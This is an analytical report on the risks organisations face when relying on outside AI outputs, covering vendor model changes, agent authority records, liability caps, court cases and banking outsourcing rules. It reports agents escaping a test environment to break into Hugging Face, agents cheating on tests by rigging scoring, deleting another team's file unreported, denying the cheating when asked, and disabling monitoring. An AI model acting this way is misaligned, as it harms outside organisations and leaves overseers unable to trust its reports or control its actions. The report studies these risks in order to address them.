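| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The researchers designed the altered models themselves to represent small changes, so the comparison may favor their method. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts, returned log probabilities.

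They also monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none occurred at the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. A host can change how it runs an open-weight model even when the file published by Meta or Alibaba stays the same. The researchers had no list of true changes to check against, so they flagged only very large jumps. They asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes. Two declined to give details, though one of them said it made changes regularly, and the other two didn't reply.

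A company that runs a test every week with a 5% cutoff should expect two or three false alarms a year. With a 0.1% cutoff, it should expect about one every 19 years, but it will miss more of the small changes. The tests also don't show whether a change made the model worse. It helps to also have a contract that requires the vendor to give notice, because the vendor can then explain the change, and the test can catch changes the vendor didn't mention.

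System A presumably gives the same score whenever it gets the same patient data, so the hospital with four linked systems could check for changes without statistics. It could run the same invented patients through System A every month and compare the scores. If an invented 82-year-old's score had dropped, the hospital would have seen it at the first check after the update. The staff would still have to work out what that meant for the ward alarms.

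### Why a finished document defeats these tests

A consultant's report gives the client only one sample. The client doesn't know the prompts, and the consultant may have edited the answers or combined the work of several models with their own. If the client compared the report with one chatbot text, a permutation test could never find a difference, because there are only two ways to assign the two texts to groups and both give the same MMD². The client can't use the rank-based test either, because it requires many prompts, even though it needs only one answer to each.

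A classifier that recognizes a model's style can work on a single text. Cai and colleagues report that an earlier classifier could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. But those tests used unedited answers from a known set of models, and when Cai and colleagues tried the approach on quantized versions, it did no better than chance. A client might be justified in questioning a consultant over such a result, but not in refusing to pay.

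The client could learn more if the consultant shared its prompts and the name of the exact model. The client could then rerun the prompts and check whether the output contained the report's claims. This would probably be more useful for finding errors than for proving which model wrote which parts.

### What can a supplier hand over?

When testing is impossible, a recipient has to rely on documents. AI developers publish model cards and system cards, which describe a model, its intended uses and its test results. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined public disclosures by nine developers that sell API access, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

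| What the developer makes public | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a fixed version that customers can choose | 5 |
| A list of which version each general model name currently refers to | 2 |
| The exact version that the safety tests covered | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that they are getting the tested version | 0 |

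The documents are often long and detailed, but a customer can't tie them to the model that answers its requests. Only Anthropic names the exact version, and Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit because some of its results come from other internal versions. The model behind a general name can also change often. Over 19 months, "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases.

Chatbot outputs are harder to trace than API outputs. None of the seven developers that offer both discloses which exact version runs its chatbot at a given time. So even a consultant who keeps perfect notes could tell the client the date and the product, but not the version.

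Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public material, and a large customer may get more information under a contract. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall also found that terms of service at six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, or ban competing uses in language broad enough that it might cover benchmarking. These terms are probably not aimed at a customer checking its own service, but the customer should read them before it sends thousands of test prompts.

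Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each model version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A customer that records the hash when it approves a model can request the same version later, but it still has to trust Replicate to run that version.

An AI bill of materials could bring such details together by listing the models, datasets and software in a product, with their versions and sources. It is based on the lists software companies already make of their components. If a hiring vendor's list named the model under its ranker, an employer could find out whether a newly discovered fault affected the ranker. But the vendor can list only what it knows. If its product calls a hosted model by a general name, the entry will be out of date once that name refers to a new version. A list of parts also doesn't show what happens when they interact, which was the problem in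 the hospital.

Logs are more useful for reconstructing a particular output because they can show the prompt, the time and the reply. But when the recipient gets a finished document, the consultant holds the logs and can leave things out. The EU code also treats logging as a complement to marks, according to the law firm PLMJ. A provider that records its outputs can later check whether a given text is among them, but it has to store a great deal of its customers' material. The duties described earlier will make some logs and technical documents compulsory for EU high-risk systems.

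An outside audit can reveal more than any of these, because the auditor may see the model, the training data and the logs. But few buyers in the Ethisphere survey had audited even half of their vendors. An audit also describes a system as it was on a certain date. If the vendor can't show which version the auditor examined, the buyer has the same problem as with a system card.

A client who receives a consultant's report may do better to ask for the working file, with the prompts, the AI's replies and a link to every source. The client can't confirm that the file is complete, but it can open ten of the references to check them. Even a careless consultant will often notice cited books that can't be found while adding the links.

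## What changes when the output is an action taken by an agent?

A client can check the references in a consultant's report before relying on them, but if a supplier's agent cancels an order in a retailer's portal at 3 a.m., the cancellation takes effect hours before the retailer's staff can review it. The staff may be able to restore the order, but nobody can take back data that an agent has copied. A rule that a person must review AI output can prevent such harm only if the portal holds each action until someone approves it.

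An agent with internet access can also affect organizations that have never dealt with whoever runs it. The invented reading list, by contrast, reached the *Sun-Times* through two sales, and the parties could have set terms at each one.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

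The agents worked under OpenAI's internal rules, which should have kept them away from other companies' computers. Hugging Face had security rules for its own systems, but no say in which models OpenAI tested or how closely anyone watched them. The safeguards on OpenAI's commercial products didn't protect Hugging Face either. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes those safeguards while it trains and experiments with models.

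According to the complaint, OpenAI, which ran the agents, says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) dates Hugging Face's public disclosure to 16 July and OpenAI's confirmation to 21 July. Hugging Face also found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, so it had to answer to its own customers for what another company's agents did.

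It is harder to identify who owed notice to Hugging Face. The 72-hour deadline in the GSA clause protects a government customer, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this test. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, so a victim may not be told. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions. An experimental model that escapes from a closed test doesn't fit clearly into either category.

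### California's lawsuit and the Commission's questions

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, alleging that they misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that the company ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks.

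California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two state laws that don't require a contract between a company and the people it harms. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control over agents but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, an outside organization that relied on OpenAI's public reports would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

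California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, as well as restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would be $400,000. A different count could produce a much larger sum, but the court orders probably matter more to other companies in Hugging Face's position.

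OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His point about other labs is a fair objection to suing one company, but it is a weaker answer on foreseeability, since a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

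The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

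These are sensible questions, but the companies hold nearly all the evidence needed to answer them. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check them. If California proves the difference between 27 and 80 incidents, that would be a good reason to do so.

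### When a vendor's agent cheats on the acceptance test

Most organizations will probably encounter agents through a vendor. Suppose a hospital hires a software firm to repair its billing program and agrees to pay once the program passes 200 tests. The firm gives the job to an agent, which could fix the program or alter the tests so that they always pass. The hospital sees 200 passes either way, and the firm may not know which happened.

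The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests each model in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

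The last column below is calculated from Gray Swan's results. It assumes that a vendor's agent would cheat at the same rate on a customer's work and that tasks are independent of each other.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Almost certain |

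A buyer can safely conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash is a worse choice than GPT-6.2 Astra for work that nobody will inspect closely. Smaller differences between models are weaker evidence. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which suggests about 125 runs per model, so a cheating rate of 0.8% could come from a single run. A model with a true cheating rate of 3% has about an 11% chance of cheating at most once in 125 runs. For Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same score as Fable 5.2, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

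The results also come from models in Gray Swan's own scenarios, while a customer gets a product to which the vendor has added instructions, tools and perhaps other models. The instructions alone can make a large difference. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by Dreadnode, a security company, that tried 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set prohibited specific kinds of cheating and warned that cheats would fail. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models stricter instructions increased cheating. A contract requiring the vendor to tell its agents not to cheat is therefore worth having, but it isn't enough.

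With the basic instructions, the models in the Dreadnode study passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A customer who saw only the passes would have overestimated their success rate by more than half. The tasks involved hacking, which probably leads to more cheating than billing software does.

Asking an agent what it did is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The people in the Lacey and *Sun-Times* cases did admit using AI when asked.

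Keeping some tests private and running them on the buyer's own computers, where the vendor's agent can't see or change them, would catch an agent that rigged the 200 tests. It wouldn't catch the deleted file, because the store did have more free space. To find side effects, the buyer needs a log of what the agent did, and the contract has to require one.

Nobody knows how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports from public posts. An AI classifier labeled 237 of them as unauthorized access and 121 as severe. The reports are unverified. They also come from users, so they probably leave out many harms to outside organizations, which may not know that an agent was responsible.

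### Why Article 25 fits agents badly

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company can become the provider of an AI system by changing its intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. This assumes that someone chose the new purpose. Schnurr describes a general-purpose system whose provider adds planning and the use of outside tools. Once a company connects the agent to its internal systems, it may start doing high-risk tasks that nobody deployed it for. He thinks Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behavior.

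For example, a warehouse company might tell an agent to reduce overtime costs. The agent reads the attendance records, scores each worker's reliability, and gives the best shifts to those with high scores. Allocating work based on people's behavior is on the Act's high-risk list. The company asked only for lower costs, and the agent's provider sold it as an office assistant.

If the warehouse company is now the provider, it has a duty to assess the system before use, but the system is already in use. If the original provider is responsible, it must answer for every method its product might find in any customer's business. If neither is responsible, the workers lose the protection they would have had if the company had bought a shift-scoring program. Holding the original provider responsible has some appeal where it advertises its agent as able to run a whole department. In most other cases,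 treating the company as the provider is more practical because the company can see its own shift schedule, but it needs time to stop or comply once it finds out.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Chris Reed and five student researchers, distinguishes the "goal autonomy" of an agent's user, who chooses what to achieve, from the "solution autonomy" of the agent, which chooses how. The difficulty is that Article 25 depends on purpose, which people usually express as a goal, but in the warehouse the risk came from the agent's method.

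### Responsibility for risks the user can't know

Reed and his co-authors write that most regulation assumes an organization can foresee and control the risks of its activities. Agents weaken both abilities. An agent can change its methods as it gets new information, recruit other AI systems, and give a plausible explanation for its actions that need not reflect the real cause. Users may also not know about risks their suppliers created.

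Regulators still tend to hold the organization that uses the system responsible. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minority groups as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defense.

In practice, regulators are often lenient toward organizations that followed official guidance, so the standard is closer to due diligence than to absolute responsibility. But none of the UK regulators in the paper had finished guidance on autonomous AI, which leaves users unsure what due diligence would require.

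The paper also argues that this system discourages monitoring. An organization that watches its agents closely collects proof that it knew about a problem, and one finding of bias at a bank could reveal breaches of financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act. California's complaint illustrates the incentive, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A regulator could reduce the problem by being more lenient with organizations that report problems quickly, as the UK's data protection regulator already does to some extent.

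A clinic can't predict everything an agent will do, but it can decide whether the agent may email patients or only draft the emails. Reed and his co-authors argue that users must set technical limits on what an agent can do, because reviewing its decisions afterward isn't enough. This seems a fair basis for holding users responsible, since they can choose those limits. The case for sharing responsibility with suppliers is stronger where the harm comes from a defect that such limits couldn't have contained. That argument doesn't help OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the test.

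Microsoft funded the research. It has an interest on both sides, as a supplier that would take on more duties and as a large user of agents.

### Identifiers and records of authority

When the retailer's staff find the canceled order, they need to know who ran the agent and whether it had permission. Alan Chan and co-authors proposed in 2024 that AI systems carry identifiers, which would let the other party look up details such as the system's documentation and past incidents. In 2025, Tobin South and co-authors proposed adding a signed record of delegated authority. The record would link an agent to the person it acts for and to the limits on what it may do, building on existing standards that let someone give an app limited access to an account.

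The supplier's record might allow its agent to view stock and change orders worth up to $5,000. The portal would check the record before acting, and would hold a $40,000 cancellation until a person at the supplier approved it. This restores some of the control a recipient has over a document. It also gives both companies the same evidence if they disagree.

The record would also help to settle who can rely on what an agent does. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, has a model law on automated contracts, which is binding only where a country has adopted it. It makes the user of an automated system responsible for the system's transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realized, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A retailer that accepted a cancellation far above the limit in the record would struggle to claim it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

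A delegation record describes what an agent may do, so it can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it has. The agent that deleted another team's file presumably had permission to delete files. When an agent recruits other agents, it has to pass the record on to them, and each agent can have no more authority than the one that recruited it. Otherwise, the retailer will face an agent whose permission it can't trace. A buyer also won't want a seller to know that its agent may pay up to $12 per unit, so the record could show that an order is within the limit without revealing the limit.

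Identifiers work only if agents present them, and an agent that has escaped its operator's controls may not. Identifiers would therefore probably have done little to help Hugging Face during the attack. A website could refuse every agent without an identifier, but it would first have to distinguish agents from people. An identifier also proves only who issued it, like the signature on an image.

Companies have also published standards for agents that deal with each other. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, an agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how to log in to it. Google's payments protocol from the same year adds signed records of what a customer authorized. These protocols help with compatibility, and a retailer could build its $5,000 check on them, but a message format doesn't settle who must pay for a mistake or how quickly one company must warn another.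 EU advice on agents is also at an early stage, and at its November meeting the AI Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing whether to work on them.

None of these designs includes a duty to notify strangers, which is what Hugging Face needed most. An inexpensive first step would be for every organization that runs agents to publish a contact that someone monitors at all hours, and to promise a reply within a fixed time. Internet network operators already publish contacts for reporting abuse. A victim would still have to notice the intrusion itself, but it could then use the contact even if the agent carried no identifier, provided it could trace the traffic to the operator's network.

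## Who bears the loss when an outside AI output causes harm?

When a supplier's agent wrongly cancels a retailer's order, the retailer can claim its losses from the supplier if their contract allows. The supplier can try to recover the money from the company whose model ran the agent, under a separate contract with its own limits. The limits in both contracts largely decide who pays and affect who tries to prevent such mistakes.

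### What vendors' standard terms cover

The two contract terms that matter most are the liability cap and the indemnity. A liability cap limits how much one party may have to pay the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs if an outsider makes a claim against it.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for deciding whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. The customer must also warn its own users to check factual statements before relying on them. Anthropic doesn't promise that outputs are accurate, so a wrong answer may not breach the contract. If the customer has a claim, the terms cap Anthropic's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude lost profits, contracts and data, even when Anthropic could have foreseen the loss.

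Similarly, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement made the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of outputs, though OpenAI promised that its services would broadly match their documentation. The current version took effect in January 2026 and keeps the 12-month liability cap, according to a summary in *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the clause that excludes gross negligence and willful misconduct from the cap. Google's terms for its Gemini API also use a 12-month cap, and ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets Google supply the service again instead of paying.

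Customers have even less protection when they use early versions of a product. Google Cloud's *Service Terms* limit Google's liability for "preview" and "experimental" features to $25,000 or the normal cap, whichever is lower, and provide no indemnity. An employee who switches on a preview feature can therefore weaken their company's legal position without anyone signing a new contract.

Anthropic and OpenAI both indemnify paying business customers, without a liability cap, against claims that an output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. This is reasonable because the developer can inspect the training data and the customer can't. But the exceptions are wide. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude API outputs that someone has modified or combined with another company's products, so a consultant who reviews the text as advised and rewrites half of it may lose the protection.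 The indemnity also covers only OpenAI's customer, the consultant, and not the client who receives the report.

The same terms make users responsible for overseeing agents and for the actions agents take on their behalf. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, analyzed 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they generally give users rights in the output and leave them responsible for its correctness, however much the agent did alone. Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the consumer terms of six generative AI services and found that all six disclaimed any assurance of quality, for paying users as well as free ones.

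Liability caps are also common in ordinary software contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with software-as-a-service contracts, using data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts.

| Contract term | AI vendors | Software services generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
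| Promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

AI vendors cap their liability only slightly more often, but they make promises about their products much less often. A customer normally needs a broken promise before it can claim anything up to the cap. Mack's figures are undated and the sample may not be typical, though they fit the standard terms above.

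Large customers can negotiate for more protection. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports that sophisticated buyers now push for performance warranties and audit rights, partly because AI agents give people less chance to catch mistakes. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* adds that more expensive enterprise plans can come with higher liability caps. But a version of the agreement that OpenAI offers to US agencies through GSA's standing contracts still makes the customer solely responsible for checking accuracy.

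### Why a low cap can leave nobody checking

Suppose an AI vendor supplies a company with credit scores for the company's business customers. Each year there is a 2% chance of an error that costs $100,000, so the expected annual loss is $2,000. The vendor could spend $500 to test its model on the company's data, which would prevent 80% of such errors. The company could spend $3,000 to have its staff check the scores, which would prevent 50%.

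Only the vendor's check is worth doing. It costs $500 and avoids an expected $1,600 of losses, while the company's check costs $3,000 and avoids $1,000. The cheapest arrangement is for the vendor to check and the company to accept the remaining risk, which together costs them $900 a year, made up of $500 for the check and $400 in expected losses.

The vendor has a financial reason to run its check only if it would have to pay enough of the loss. The check has a 1.6% chance of preventing an error (80% of 2%), so on average it saves the vendor 1.6% of its liability. That saving exceeds the check's $500 cost only when the liability is above $31,250.

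| Vendor's liability for an error | Expected saving to the vendor from checking | Does it pay the vendor to check? | Expected yearly cost to both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (no cap) | $1,600 | Yes | $900 |
| $36,000 | $576 | Yes | $900 |
| $12,000 | $192 | No | $2,000 |
| Nothing | $0 | No | $2,000 |

With a 12-month cap, a customer paying $3,000 a month is in the second row and one paying $1,000 a month is in the third. The smaller customer bears $88,000 of any loss, but its own check would save it only $880 a year in expected losses, so it doesn't check either. If the loss is lost profits, which the standard terms exclude, both customers are in the last row, whatever they pay.

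The vendor and customer could fix this with a side deal in which the customer pays for the check. At the $12,000 cap, the check would save the customer an expected $1,408 a year, and the vendor needs at least $308 to make it worthwhile, so any fee between those amounts benefits both. But the customer needs to know that the vendor did the check, and may get only an attestation. A higher cap avoids that problem because the vendor then loses money if it skips the check.

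There are also good reasons to cap liability. A model developer doesn't know whether a request will produce a birthday poem or a loan decision, and unlimited liability would raise prices for everyone or lead developers to ban risky uses. One fix can also protect many customers. The same $500 test would pay for itself if it covered three customers with $12,000 caps. The example is therefore most relevant to checks that a vendor must do separately for each customer, such as measuring how a hiring tool treats that employer's applicants. Vendors also care about their reputations, although a mistake that affects one small customer may never become public.

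Sometimes the recipient is better placed to check an output. If opening the references in a report costs $200 and would catch half the errors, saving an expected $1,000, the recipient should do it even if the vendor pays nothing. The invented citations in Deloitte's Australian report and the Lacey brief were probably errors of this kind. A cap on the vendor's liability does the most harm when the vendor can see the problem and the recipient can't.

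A consultant that uses a chatbot to prepare a client's report is often in a worse position than either the client or the chatbot's vendor. It may have to refund the client's fee if the report is bad. But if the vendor's contract caps liability at 12 months of fees, the consultant could recover no more than a year's subscription, and probably nothing if the vendor never promised accuracy.

### When the injured person never signed the contract

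A liability cap binds the vendor and its customer, but not a passenger or job applicant who has no contract with the vendor. Courts have begun to decide whom such people can hold responsible.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, began when Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy page, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. Moffatt brought a claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

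Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot gave. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of its website over another. He awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees.

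The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was tiny. But Rivers held the airline responsible without needing to know who had built the chatbot or whose model it used. A recipient that puts outside AI in front of its customers is probably safest assuming that it will be held responsible too. It can then seek compensation from its vendor, up to the liability cap in their contract.

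*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the injured person can sue the vendor directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleges that Workday's screening software unlawfully rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued in February 2023 without naming any employer, according to Chang (2026). Workday argued that it was only a software vendor.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main part of *Mobley v. Workday* to continue. She held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring authority to Workday, which would make it their agent under discrimination law, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (quoted in Epstein Becker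 Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*). She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday was an employment agency, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That left the disparate impact claim, which doesn't require proof of intent.

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley pursue the age claim for a nationwide group, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. The common question is whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages applicants over 40. Applicants aged 40 or older whom employers rejected through Workday's platforms must opt in to join. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, a view that two federal appeals courts share. Lin rejected the argument, HR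 Dive reported.

In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss the claims under California's employment discrimination law because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that she granted the rest of Workday's motion. Many AI vendors are based in California, so this reasoning could matter to applicants in other states if it survives appeal. Lin has allowed the plaintiffs to try to prove that the tools discriminate and that Workday was the employers' agent, but she hasn't decided either question.

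Chang defends the agency theory as ordinary common law but would limit it to vendors that take a substantive part in hiring decisions, excluding those that merely supply a tool. This distinction seems right in principle but may be hard to apply. Software that ranks candidates for a recruiter to read could fall on either side, depending on whether the recruiter reads past the first page.

Direct liability restores the vendor's incentive to check. If the $100,000 loss in the example fell on applicants who could sue the vendor, a cap in the employer's contract would not limit their claims. But an indemnity can shift the loss back to the customer. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement required customers to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customers' own applications or content, and the cap didn't apply to that duty. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower and mainly covers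 the customer's inputs and prohibited uses.

Agency also doesn't solve the problem of combinations. In the earlier hiring example, two products each passed the four-fifths rule but failed it when used together. Each vendor could defend itself with its own ratio of 0.85, and the employer would still be the only party responsible for the combined ratio of 0.72.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a case is too technically complex to prove in the normal way, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows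 that it is likely. A company that refuses to disclose evidence a court has ordered also risks a presumption against it.

Several of the rules suit AI supply chains. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A manufacturer stays responsible for defects caused by updates it controls. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it. If a late alarm harmed a patient in the hospital with four linked AI systems, the makers of System A and System C couldn't defend themselves simply by showing that each system worked properly on its own. No contract can exclude or limit liability to the injured person.

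But the directive does little for a company that relied on a faulty output, because only natural persons can claim. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. This excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the data also has private uses. They can't recover for financial loss alone or for discrimination. The directive's preamble also excludes information as such from what counts as a product, so a consultant's PDF isn't a product just because software wrote it.

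In the hospital example, the patient could claim compensation, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of a canceled surgery list or a damaged reputation. The company with the faulty credit scores could recover nothing under it. Both would have to rely on their contracts and on national negligence law, which normally requires them to prove fault inside a system they can't inspect.

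The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims, would also have helped business recipients. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Any victim could have used it, including companies. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. Critics had argued that the proposal duplicated the new product rules. This was partly true for injured consumers, but those rules offered little to business recipients.

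### Insurance

Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies, so a company that can't recover a loss from its vendor may not be able to recover it from its insurer either. State of AI's *AI in Client-Facing Contracts*, a secondhand account for companies that sell services, describes a Hamilton exclusion for professional liability policies that removes cover for claims "in any way involving" generative AI. W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including those for directors and for professional errors. Its published wording extends to an insured company's failure to detect content that a third party made with AI, as when the firm published its consultant's chatbot report without knowing where the text came from.

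AI exclusions apply only if a policy includes them, and there is no good public count of how many do. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, made optional generative AI exclusions available for general liability policies from January 2026. Some insurers sell cover for AI failures, as Munich Re has since 2018. A recipient should read its policy at renewal and ask specifically about AI that its suppliers use, because a question about its own AI use would miss this.

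### How banks handle outsourced work

Bank supervisors have dealt with outside suppliers for decades. Their basic rule is that a bank can outsource an activity but remains responsible for it. The Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators set this out in joint guidance in June 2023. The EU put it into law with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025 and covers suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT).

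| | US guidance of 2023 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance for banks and their examiners | Binding law |
| Records of suppliers | An inventory of outside relationships, with closer attention to critical ones | A register of all ICT service contracts, in a standard format that supervisors can collect |
| Subcontractors | Banks consider how far the supplier relies on them and what controls it has | For critical or important functions, firms must assess the subcontracting chain and set conditions for it |
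| Contract terms | Suggested terms on audits, incidents, performance and liability | Mandatory terms, including audit and exit rights for critical or important functions |
| Supervisors' power over suppliers | Regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks | EU authorities oversee suppliers they designate as critical |
| A consultant's one-off report | Covered, since consultants count as outside relationships | Usually not covered, because it isn't an ongoing digital service |

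The US guidance covers the finished deliverable, which the EU AI Act and the final GSA clause largely do not. It gives a bank a reason to find out whether a consultant used AI, though it doesn't tell the bank to ask. It also advises banks to consider whether a supplier's liability limit is proportionate to the bank's possible loss. The company in the worked example would have noticed the problem if it had made that comparison.

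Guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models, also covers models that banks buy. Under the 2011 version, banks were expected to apply broadly the same principles to a vendor's model as to their own. They were to get evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested it, check that it worked for their own purposes, and plan for losing access to it. If the vendor kept the code secret, they were to rely more on testing outcomes. In April 2026 the regulators replaced this with shorter guidance, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is changing quickly. The general vendor rules still apply to a bank that rents a large language model, but the detailed advice on validating models doesn't.

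### Does the banking approach work for AI vendors?

There is little direct evidence, and the best comes from a survey of 118 financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. Three-quarters of the firms already used AI, and about a third of all their AI uses came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. While 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, 46% said they only partly understood it, which the survey linked to third-party models. British firms were already under outsourcing rules much like those above, so the rules hadn't given most of them a full understanding of the AI they had bought. They may still know more than companies without such rules, but the survey had no comparison group.

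In a 2024 trial, EU supervisors checked nearly 1,000 financial firms' DORA registers, and only 6.5% passed all the data quality tests. About half of the others failed fewer than five of the 116 tests, so many of the mistakes were probably minor, and the trial took place before the law applied. But even an accurate register is a list of contracts and subcontractors, and a cloud company's name on that list doesn't show which model version scored a loan application.

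The approach gives the bank a strong reason to check, because its supervisor can punish it for a vendor's failure. In the worked example, though, the vendor could check much more cheaply, so making the bank responsible helps only if the bank uses its bargaining power to make the vendor check or pays it to do so. The rule also doesn't compensate the bank. After a failure, the cap still limits its claim against the vendor.

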